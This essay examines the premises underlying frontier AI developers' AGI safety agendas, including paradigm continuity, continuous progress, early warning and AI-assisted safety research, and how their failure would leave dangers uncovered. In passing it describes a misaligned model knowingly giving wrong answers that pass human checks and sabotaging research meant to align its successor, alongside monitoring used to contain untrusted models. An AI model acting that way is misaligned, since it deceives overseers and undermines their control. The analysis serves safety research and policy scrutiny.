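# The planning assumptions behind frontier developers' AGI safety agendas, and what follows if they fail

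## What an AGI safety agenda is and why it rests on premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are trying to build it. An AGI safety agenda is a developer's account of how it intends to make such systems safe by technical means: how it would train, supervise and test them, and restrict what they can access. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published such agendas.

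The developers were writing about systems that did not yet exist, so they had to assume some things about how AI would develop. Each of these claims is a premise, though developers usually write "assumption". A false premise can be harmless if the developer only prepared for something that never happened, but it may also mean that the developer prepared for the wrong thing.

### What the developers are trying to prevent

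Definitions of AGI differ between companies, and even within one. Google (2025) describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". Neither description is specific enough to be much use for planning. Google DeepMind's agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the "Exceptional AGI" level from an existing scale, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that only equalled the average person at most desk work would fall well short of this level. The level is an illustration, because different harms require different abilities, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect no single point at which all the dangers appear.

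Google DeepMind wants to avoid severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They deliberately leave the exact threshold open. The permanent destruction of humanity would meet it, but a self-driving car crash would not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly with human drivers. For cases in between, they hold that society, rather than Google DeepMind, should draw the line. That view is defensible, but it makes the plan harder to judge, because nobody can say exactly which outcomes would count as its failure.

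The paper then groups the routes to harm mainly by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, a user instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, a model might give confident answers that pass human checking although it knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" here includes acting on a bias absorbed in training, but not acting out of ignorance. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake. The plan excludes mistakes because, according to the paper, ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely. It also excludes structural risks, which are harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems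 interact and no single one is at fault.

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment more broadly, as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. That would probably include the power-grid accident. A promise to work on misalignment therefore covers more when it comes from OpenAI than from Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's proposals illustrate what an agenda contains. Against misuse, the company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company tries to keep that ability from people who would misuse it by guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training the model to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and monitoring use. Against misalignment, it tries to train a model that pursues the intended goal. In case that fails, it also limits the model's access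 and monitors it closely, much as a firm would with an employee it cannot trust. The training depends on someone being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which becomes hard once the model is more capable than its supervisors. DeepMind is therefore interested in amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge outputs that they could not judge unaided. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge to consider.

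All of this is technical, and Shah and colleagues call it only half of the picture. If one developer protects its models and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure developer's models.

### The evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues argue that the sensible response to many risks of a new technology is to add a few precautions and otherwise wait and see, an approach they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases the product in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults, and tightens safety where trouble appears. The great advantage of this approach is that safety measures address real problems. Early rules can be expensive and protect nobody. Shah and colleagues give the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

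This method fails for severe harms, because the first observation might be the catastrophe itself. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon could ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because a test could have caused it. But developers who design protections before a danger exists have little evidence to work from, and their measures may prove unworkable, excessive or unnecessary. The first International AI Safety Report of 2025 calls this choice between acting on little evidence and waiting until it may be too late the "evidence dilemma".

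Unlike the physicists, AI developers have no theory from which to calculate what a more capable model will do. OpenAI does not assume that theoretical principles alone can predict the problems of alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend), and it regards lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly argues that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies for anyone to explore them by reasoning alone.

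By its own account, OpenAI has already misjudged this dilemma once. It initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, but adds that it led the company to discover iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from each. The mistake did little harm. OpenAI was too cautious with a weak model, so we can learn little from it about how much harm too little caution would do with a strong model.

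Google DeepMind eases this dilemma by splitting the risks. Its researchers work now on dangers where they can foresee how the dangerous ability would come about. They defer the rest, expecting that someone will foresee each risk before it causes harm. The deferred risks include AI systems that edit their own weights, systems whose goals drift as they reason, and the novel dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Deferral helps because a safeguard is much easier to design once researchers know how the ability arises. But it assumes that the deferred dangers will become visible early enough and that safety research will then move fast enough. Shah and colleagues are open about this. They expect to see the deferred risks coming because AI progress does not usually jump, and they add the condition that safety research speeds up alongside everything else.

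Shah and colleagues consider it infeasible to develop an effective safety strategy without a basic model of how people will build AI. Their own proposals show why. Amplified oversight, for example, produces a training signal, so it is useful if developers keep making AI by training it and of little use if they find an entirely different method. The strategy also depends on how much time is left. Some safety approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready soon, while rougher, more empirical ones can be. Because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour measures that fit into today's development process and that a developer could put in place at short notice. A planner who felt sure of having until 2060 could reasonably favour the slower approaches that might give stronger guarantees.

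Anthropic went some way towards planning without a forecast. In 2023 it described its plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change, and it spread its research over optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. These scenarios differed in how hard it would be to make AI safe, but the company held a fairly definite view of how AI would develop. It believed that more computation brings more capable models and that rapid progress would probably continue. It conceded that this whole view might be wrong, but its decision to do safety research on the largest models made most sense if the view was right.

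OpenAI's safety agenda shows how much can depend on a single premise, because the company changed its mind about one. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a sudden moment at which its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practice for that moment, and a developer should treat today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because each release teaches the developer how to make the next system safe. People who held the older view saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who held the newer one saw it as a chance to learn.

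### The documents and their status in December 2026

Of the four main documents, the paper by Shah and colleagues is the most explicit about its premises. It lists its assumptions, gives evidence for them and explains what follows for the plan. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 2 April of that year as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. The paper describes itself as a research agenda and a roadmap, and says that many problems remain open. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that it "remains the best place to read our overarching vision", though their team's work has moved on somewhat. The team used to avoid the day-to-day problems of Gemini, the company's main family of models, because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that present models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed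 up AI research that progress on aligning present models will carry over.

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 to set out its principles and short-term preparations. The company wanted a gradual transition to AGI, releasing less powerful systems first so that people and institutions had time to adapt. It planned to use AI to help humans evaluate complex outputs and, in the longer term, to come up with better alignment techniques. The text is now historical, but OpenAI still had it online in June 2026, with no notice that anything had replaced it.

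OpenAI's more recent guide to its thinking is the 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it presents as a "current snapshot" of its principles. One principle is to look for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. OpenAI admits that nobody has yet proven that greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence.

OpenAI has published two more texts since. In his statement of principles of 26 April 2026, Altman extends the idea of iterative deployment to society as a whole and does not claim to replace any earlier text. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing*, a Euronews report, read the statement as a sign that the company cares less about AGI than it once did and more about rolling out its technology broadly. That may be right about emphasis, but Altman still describes the mission as AGI that benefits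 everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, covers procedure: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023 to explain to a growing public why it expected rapid progress and what it planned to do about the risks. It too is now a historical document, although Anthropic still had it online under its original date in July 2026. The company now also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines, which does not restate the 2023 reasoning. In the update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired its alignment goal in its existing form while it reconsiders which goals are most effective. In the roadmap, Anthropic also finds it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems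 could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, in AI among other fields. This is a much more urgent forecast than the one it made in 2023, when it spoke of very large effects "perhaps in the coming decade".

The same companies also publish capability-threshold frameworks, which are easy to confuse with agendas. In a framework, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them and ties safeguards to the results. An agenda covers how to create safeguards that would work, including for abilities no model has yet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which include such thresholds.

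OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example. In May 2026, the company still described it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The four premises

Shah and colleagues list five assumptions, and a close reader can find others in all of these documents. Four premises bear most directly on whether the plans would work:

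- Developers will go on building the most capable AI in the current way, by learning and search, with growing computation and data and better algorithms.
- General capability will make no large jumps relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into it, however fast it grows in calendar time.
- Signs of each serious danger will appear early enough for developers to recognise them and act before the harm occurs.
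- AI will help enough with safety research for safety measures to keep pace with what AI systems can do.

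## Finding the premises and deciding which ones the plan depends on

Military planners faced a similar problem before AI developers did. Around 1990, the US Army was trying to work out how it should fight up to 30 years ahead. It had been extending current trends into one likely future, and the end of the Cold War made any single future a poor bet. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, tried starting from the plan instead and asking what its authors had taken for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the resulting method into five steps:

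1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
2. Identify the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the period that the plan covers.
3. Define signposts: events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if that would be welcome).
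5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

The last three steps can come in any order once the first two are complete. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaces "important" with "load-bearing" and explains the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. If the dinner is a first date, the assumption that the guest is free that evening is both load-bearing and vulnerable. The weather forecast is a signpost. If the car is unreliable, having a garage repair it is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Joining an auto club is a hedging action, because it doesn't prevent a breakdown but helps if one happens.

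"Load-bearing" is a better term than "important", which RAND used in an unusual sense. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations, and it had spent a lot of money and effort preparing for that. But it would have operated the same way if it had fought alone, so Dewar and colleagues did not count the assumption as important. They did count the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective, because the Army's concept made little sense without it.

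Nobody had written that second assumption down. The researchers found 23 assumptions in the Army's documents and in interviews with the people who drafted them, of which 15 were explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they print, only the implicit ones were arguably important. To find such assumptions, they looked for statements that express a real choice and asked what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" expresses a real choice, but a promise to produce the best soldiers doesn't, because no army would choose otherwise. They also looked for things the plan relied on without any fallback.

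No one has shown that the method makes plans succeed more often, and Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented. The method's first two steps are still useful for judging a safety agenda, because an outsider can carry them out with little more than the published text.

### The premises on Google DeepMind's list

Shah and colleagues have done part of the work already by listing their assumptions. The list in the body of the paper has five entries, each of which justifies some part of the design:

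- The current paradigm continues. If developers still build AI by learning and search, they will need a signal that tells good actions from bad ones, which amplified oversight is meant to supply. This signal will be expensive, so Google DeepMind also plans to train models on the cases where they fail and to have cheap monitors pass only suspicious outputs on for full review.
- There is no human ceiling. AI will not stop improving when it equals the most capable people, so human supervisors will not be enough and AI has to help with the supervision.
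- Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. This justifies an anytime approach, made up of measures ready for use at short notice. It is also why the paper leaves out foundational research that might take many years.
- Automated research may set off accelerating progress. Developers would then have little calendar time to react to new problems, so AI has to speed up the safety work too.
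- Progress is approximately continuous. Google DeepMind can therefore test its methods on each generation of systems and correct them for the next. It prepares for abilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales" and leaves more powerful ones for later.

The paper's extended abstract lists only four of these. It mentions the current paradigm in passing but leaves its continuation off the list, although Shah and colleagues say they would "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach if a new paradigm replaced it. Someone who read only the abstract could easily miss the premise with the largest consequences.

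All five are load-bearing. If AI could never exceed the best humans, for example, amplified oversight would lose much of its purpose.

The paradigm premise is harder to state exactly. In the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked what it claims. Albanie, a co-author who had worked mostly on the paper's section about assumptions, called the premise quite loose. He said developers could abandon the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the premise would still hold. They could probably even switch to evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a system and keeps the ones that work best. His examples of what falls outside the paradigm were emulations of human brains and logical systems that acquire their abilities without learning.

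Filan pointed out that a loose premise is easier to believe but justifies fewer research directions. The plan does seem to depend on more than the premise covers. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues focus on abilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. If another company built the best models by evolutionary search, the premise would still be true, but those models would fall outside the paper's focus. Albanie acknowledged that amplified oversight relies on an implicit assumption about how developers will train the model. A reader should therefore test both the broad claim on the list and the narrower claim that the safety measures need.

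RAND's second step requires a time limit, because every assumption is vulnerable if the planner looks far enough ahead. Shah and colleagues argue for the paradigm premise with evidence up to 2030, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. When asked about the years after 2030, Albanie said they were not load-bearing, because Google DeepMind would very probably have made a new plan by then. That answer is sensible if the paradigm is replaced slowly, but if it is replaced suddenly, the company will need to notice in time to replan.

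### Premises elsewhere in the paper

Some of the most important premises appear outside the list, where Shah and colleagues explain which risks the plan covers and which they leave for later.

One premise is that dangerous abilities will arise in a model that some company controls. RAND's question about choices applies here, because Google DeepMind's defences against misuse, such as guarding weights and vetting users, are the right choice only if this premise holds. Shah and colleagues say that they rely on it and describe how it could fail. A dangerous ability might come from combining several components, each easy to reproduce. Protecting one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could build an unprotected copy.

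Deferral also assumes that someone will foresee each postponed risk before it causes harm. This general assumption rests on more specific forecasts, each of which can fail separately. Google DeepMind defers the risk of goal drift because, when the paper appeared, models did not seem able to learn enough during use to rebuild their picture of the world and change their goals as a result. It defers the risk from AI systems that edit their own weights because it expects AI to do research in much the same way as human researchers. A deferral is still justified only if the specific forecast behind it still holds.

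The defences against misuse depend on foresight too. According to the paper, they should extend to new dangers as long as the developer identifies those dangers before they lead to severe harm. Filan described how an AI system might discover a weakness in the world that nobody knew about and tell some of its users, who could exploit it before the developer understood what to block. Albanie agreed that the defences depend on knowing what to look for, so developers have to keep scanning for new risks. Having the most capable model first might help a developer find the weakness before others do, as Filan suggested, but only while the developer stays ahead.

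Shah and colleagues also assume that, for the foreseeable future, AI will speed up safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, at roughly similar rates. Their reason is that both kinds of research involve tasks AI can already help with, including running experiments, creating datasets and building reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. They find it hard to predict which kind will benefit more in the longer term. If capabilities research gains much more, developers may have to invest more in AI for safety research.

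For superintelligence, the plan relies on bootstrapping, in which an aligned AI system helps to align its successor. This requires Google DeepMind to have trained an aligned system by then. Its other line of defence, which uses monitoring and limited access to contain a misaligned model, could not replace an aligned system. It might prevent severe harm, but it would not make the model try its best to align its successor. The model might even sabotage the work, and people would struggle to detect this in research that nobody had done before.

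### The premises of OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a comparable list, so a reader has to separate what each company says from what its choices imply.

OpenAI states two premises. It assumes that AI progress will be continuous, which is its basis for iterative deployment, and it believes, without proof, that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence. To its credit, OpenAI says it is "open to being wrong" about how progress will unfold, but it does not say what it would do differently if it were wrong.

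OpenAI learns from deployment, so when its tests before release miss a danger, it needs the release to reveal that danger while it is still small enough to fix. OpenAI does not state this premise outright. It says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in a secure setting or limit it to trusted users. This would make the company less dependent on learning from public release, but it would still have to recognise such a model before releasing it.

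The documents use the word "paradigm" differently. OpenAI calls models that reason step by step before answering a "new paradigm", while Shah and colleagues treat them as somewhat more capable chatbots, well inside the current paradigm. So the arrival of these models did not refute Google DeepMind's premise, even though OpenAI's wording might suggest it did.

When Anthropic predicted continued progress in 2023, it named data, computation and better algorithms as the main causes, roughly the same three factors that Google DeepMind uses to define the current paradigm. But Anthropic was less confident that the results would be smooth. Its founders had helped show that models improve predictably as they get larger, but the company also wrote that large models can change suddenly and unpredictably. Both can be true if overall ability grows steadily while particular abilities appear without warning.

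Anthropic also did not assume that warning signs would be clear. It said that in its pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". It therefore said it should act as if it might be in such a scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

Anthropic's plan for those scenarios nevertheless implicitly depends on early warning. The company would provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. That works only if the company can obtain convincing evidence before somebody builds the dangerous system. But Anthropic also says the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and I can't fully reconcile that with the need for early evidence.

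### Which failures leave a danger uncovered

A load-bearing premise can fail harmlessly. If someone packing for a walk assumes that it may rain, she takes a coat, and the worst a dry day can do is make her carry it for nothing. If she assumes that it will stay dry, she leaves the coat at home and gets soaked when it rains. Both assumptions affect what she packs, but only the second can leave her without something she needs.

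A precautionary premise adds to what a developer prepares for. If it proves false, the developer has mostly wasted effort. A restrictive premise allows the developer to leave something out, so its failure can expose people to a danger nobody has prepared for. In the table, "listed" marks one of Google DeepMind's five assumptions, "inferred" marks a premise implied by a company's choices, and a dash means the premise plays no clear part in that company's agenda.

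| Premise | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Listed | Inferred | Stated as likely | Restrictive |
| AI can surpass the most capable people | Listed | Stated | Stated as possible | Precautionary |
| Very powerful AI may arrive soon | Listed | Stated | Stated | Precautionary |
| Automated research may accelerate progress | Listed | – | Stated | Precautionary |
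| General capability makes no large jumps relative to inputs | Listed | Stated more loosely | Stated with exceptions | Restrictive |
| Dangerous abilities arise in centrally developed models | Stated outside the list | – | – | Restrictive |
| Signs of danger appear early enough to act on | Stated outside the list | Inferred | Inferred | Restrictive |
| AI helps enough for safety research to keep pace | Stated outside the list | Stated as unproven | Inferred | Restrictive |
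| An aligned system is available to align its successor | Inferred | – | – | Restrictive |
| Important safety research needs frontier models | – | – | Stated | Neither |

Three of the five premises on Google DeepMind's list are precautionary. The list omits the premises about early warning and AI help, whose failure would be much more dangerous. I do not think Shah and colleagues were hiding anything, since they discuss both openly. But a reader who tested only the listed premises would spend more than half the effort on claims that can fail fairly safely.

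Some premises do not fit neatly into either kind. The premise about short timelines is precautionary, but preparing for 2030 has a downside if powerful AI arrives much later, because researchers who worked on quick measures could have spent those years on slower methods with stronger guarantees. Albanie said that uncertainty about timelines is a reason to keep some variety in the company's research, which reduces this downside.

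The paradigm premise can fail in two ways. Progress might nearly stop before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of the safety research would then lose its relevance, but the danger would also recede, and Shah and colleagues say that their approach would fail "relatively gracefully". The premise is restrictive only because a new method might instead replace the current one and produce dangerous systems that the safety measures do not fit.

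Anthropic claims that it must study frontier models. If smaller models would have been enough, the company has helped advance AI for less safety benefit than it expected. Anthropic recognised this risk in 2023, when it wrote that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies through research meant to make them safe.

### How the premises depend on each other

The failure of one premise can make others more likely to fail, so a developer that tests each premise cannot treat the results as independent.

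A paradigm shift would threaten continuity. Part of the argument for continuity is that AI research consists of many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one of them rarely moves the whole field far. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a new paradigm could bring an entirely new set of problems and a different rate of progress, and add that they would then have to rethink their approach anyway. That is true, but they would have the least time to do it then, because capabilities might be advancing suddenly.

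Deferral depends in turn on continuity. If general capability jumped, the ability behind a postponed risk might arrive without an earlier, weaker version to serve as a warning. Even if capability grew smoothly, the danger would still surprise developers if they measured the wrong things.

The premise about acceleration makes the plan depend on AI help, because the plan has to prepare for fast progress. Google DeepMind's premise of continuity doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time, so a series of small steps might take only days. Filan asked what would happen if the company had to devise new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. At some point human researchers could not keep up. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the work, and called this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan when progress is fast.

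The paper puts this more mildly, saying that its approach is not primarily aimed at building AI that can do safety research, though it could be adapted to that purpose. Albanie explained that the company now supports a more varied set of research directions and would narrow them towards automated safety research if AI development accelerated. If the company could not make a strong enough safety case, progress would have to stop. So the plan for fast progress also depends on the developer being able and willing to stop.

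Dewar gives a business example of how responding to a problem can introduce a new assumption. A company responds to a competitor's cost cutting by rebuilding its own factories in a novel way. This stretches its finances, so the strategy works only if interest rates stay stable for three years, which nobody had assumed before the company planned its response. Similarly, Google DeepMind's sensible precaution against acceleration introduces the restrictive premise that AI will help enough. A reader who classified each premise separately would miss this connection.

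Suppose, purely for illustration, that the premises about the paradigm, continuity, early warning and AI help each have a 90% chance of holding until 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. There is then roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one fails, even though each looks fairly safe on its own.

If the premises are not independent, the probability that all four hold can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if no two premises ever fail together, because their 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%. It is 90% if all four always fail together, because the chance that any of them fails is then only 10%.

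The links described above suggest at least some overlap between the futures in which different premises fail. Suppose that half of the futures with a paradigm shift also contain a large jump in capability, while each premise keeps its overall 90% chance of holding. The paradigm and continuity premises then both hold in 85% of futures, compared with 81% if they were independent. If the other two premises remain independent, the chance that all four hold rises from 66% to about 69%.

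These figures give the chance that the premises behind the plan remain true. They are not probabilities of a catastrophe, because a developer that notices a failed premise may still change course in time. Overlap makes it more likely that every premise holds, but it also means that when one fails, others are more likely to fail with it, and the total does not show this.

Safeguards can also share a premise. OpenAI uses several layers of defence, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If four layers each failed 10% of the time and were independent, they would all fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if all four depended on the same false premise, they could all fail at once.

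A fallback can have the same weakness. Suppose a developer plans to respond to a sudden jump in capability by assigning its newest AI system to safety research. The same jump may leave the developer no time to find out whether it can trust that system.

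## Testing the premise that the current paradigm continues

Shah and colleagues defend the continuation of the current paradigm at greater length than Google DeepMind's four other listed assumptions. They define the paradigm as a combination of growing computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, for example, used both learning and search. It learned from past games which moves look promising, then searched through the positions those moves could lead to.

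Shah and colleagues name two objections that would falsify the premise. Progress might hit a wall, slowing to an indefinite crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one. They answer with six claims, the first three mainly against a wall and the others against a replacement:

1. Growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven the long-run progress of AI.
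2. All three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates for another five years.
3. This growth will continue to produce meaningful gains in capability.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise over any newcomer.
5. As long as it delivers progress, developers have less reason to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise.

The first claim has the strongest support. For example, the computation needed to match a landmark 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. The third claim is an extrapolation, and Shah and colleagues claim only "reasonable support" for it.

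The fifth claim holds only if progress continues, so a stall would also weaken the case against a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs alone could push developers towards cheaper alternatives. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect new paradigms to appear when researchers can get no further with the old one. A stall would therefore be a poor reason for a safety team to relax, because it would shift money and researchers towards finding a new paradigm, which could make the team's methods obsolete.

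### Where the computation forecast stands

The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, faster than mobile phone adoption or human genome sequencing grew at their fastest. If the trend continued, a developer in 2030 could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

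Shah and colleagues argue that such a run is feasible, relying on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The study covered four possible bottlenecks. The first was power, because the run would need one to five gigawatts at one site or across several linked sites. The second was chips, but Sevilla and colleagues projected that the equivalent of 100 million NVIDIA H100s would be available for a single run, enough for one of this size. The third was data, which might have to include images and video as well as text. The fourth was time, because data takes a minimum time to pass through the network at each training step, however many chips the developer owns. Sevilla and colleagues expected none of these to stop the trend before 2030.

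The forecast still looks achievable. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run forecast for 2030 would be 400 times larger. At fourfold growth a year, that would take 4.3 years from Grok 4's release, so developers would get there in late 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects an even larger increase, to 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time.

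But Grok 4 was already a year old when it topped that list. Either developers have trained larger models without publishing the figures or growth has slowed. Growth in the underlying hardware shows some signs of slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would fall from about threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

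Progress would not stop immediately if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, a fixed budget would still buy about 4.5 times as much effective computation each year as the year before.

### Whether progress has hit a wall

More computation is only useful if it keeps making AI more capable, and prominent researchers have doubted that it will. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters in late 2024 that the age of scaling was over, though he also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, calls it premature to declare model scaling dead.

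Developers had mostly relied on scaling pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. By then they had already begun to spend more on inference, the computation that runs a finished model, so that the model could reason for longer before answering. They had also begun to spend more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Google DeepMind's definition of the paradigm covers all three.

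Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks these newer methods will soon become too expensive to scale at the same pace. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare reinforcement learning with inference. To match the gain from 100 times more inference, a developer typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The increase in reinforcement learning must be the square of the increase in inference, so 100 times more reinforcement learning gives only the same gain as ten times more inference. Developers could afford large increases at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expected that advantage to run out and progress to slow appreciably from 2027 on, rather than in 2026.

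Reinforcement learning no longer seems to be growing from a low base. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives two reasons to doubt the rest of Ord's argument. The cost of reaching any level of capability falls quickly, and the data on reinforcement learning are thin and come from early reasoning models. Developers have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since then. It can also teach a model tasks it could not otherwise do with any amount of inference.

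The record of 2026 shows that progress did not stop when Sutskever said the age of scaling was over. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had recently done:

- constructed a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move
- written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch
- translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks
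- found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

Several of these come from the developers themselves, and some of the other mathematical results on the list still need checking. Even so, it would be strange to call this a crawl. It does not refute Ord, because his prediction concerns 2027 and later.

Google DeepMind's approach would fail gracefully only if progress stopped before AI could cause severe harm. That is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's threshold differs from Google DeepMind's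 definition of severe harm, but if progress stopped in 2027, people would still have to manage models at least this capable.

Some proposed limits would apply only at even higher levels of capability. One of Genewein's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, suggests that AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model trained only on pre-industrial science would probably never arrive at quantum mechanics. If he is right, an individual system might stop improving near human level. Genewein and colleagues point out that very large numbers of such systems working together could still far exceed that level.

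### Whether a new paradigm could take over

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario that was common in AI safety circles a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects the breakthrough to come from a method that nobody has invented yet. He expects it to resemble key parts of how the human brain works and to be quite different from today's language models.

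If a small team could do this, the current paradigm's lead in funding would offer little protection. One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become feasible. He offers a few exceptions, such as the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which puts more of the wood where the batter tends to hit the ball. The bat is weak evidence about a field in which so many researchers are looking for an advantage. But Shah and colleagues also accept that the absence of a visible rival isn't decisive.

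In his interview with Albanie, Filan suggested a rough way to estimate the chance that the current paradigm continues, using Laplace's rule of succession. The rule applies to an event about which we know only that it has not happened in *n* years. The chance that it happens next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance that it does not happen for another *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the current paradigm has lasted 12 years, one of the figures Filan mentioned, it has a 13/18 or 72% chance of lasting five more. This estimate ignores everything we know about AI, and the six claims are good reasons to raise it, but they would have to raise it well above 72% to justify treating the premise as nearly certain.

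The answer also depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues distinguish between evolutions of the current paradigm and shifts away from it. Evolutions are improvements that many researchers are already pursuing with frontier models, such as longer memory or better training for agents. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation methods, which Genewein and colleagues consider nearly impossible to predict. Their examples of shifts include computing with analogue hardware and giving a system an explicit model of how the world works.

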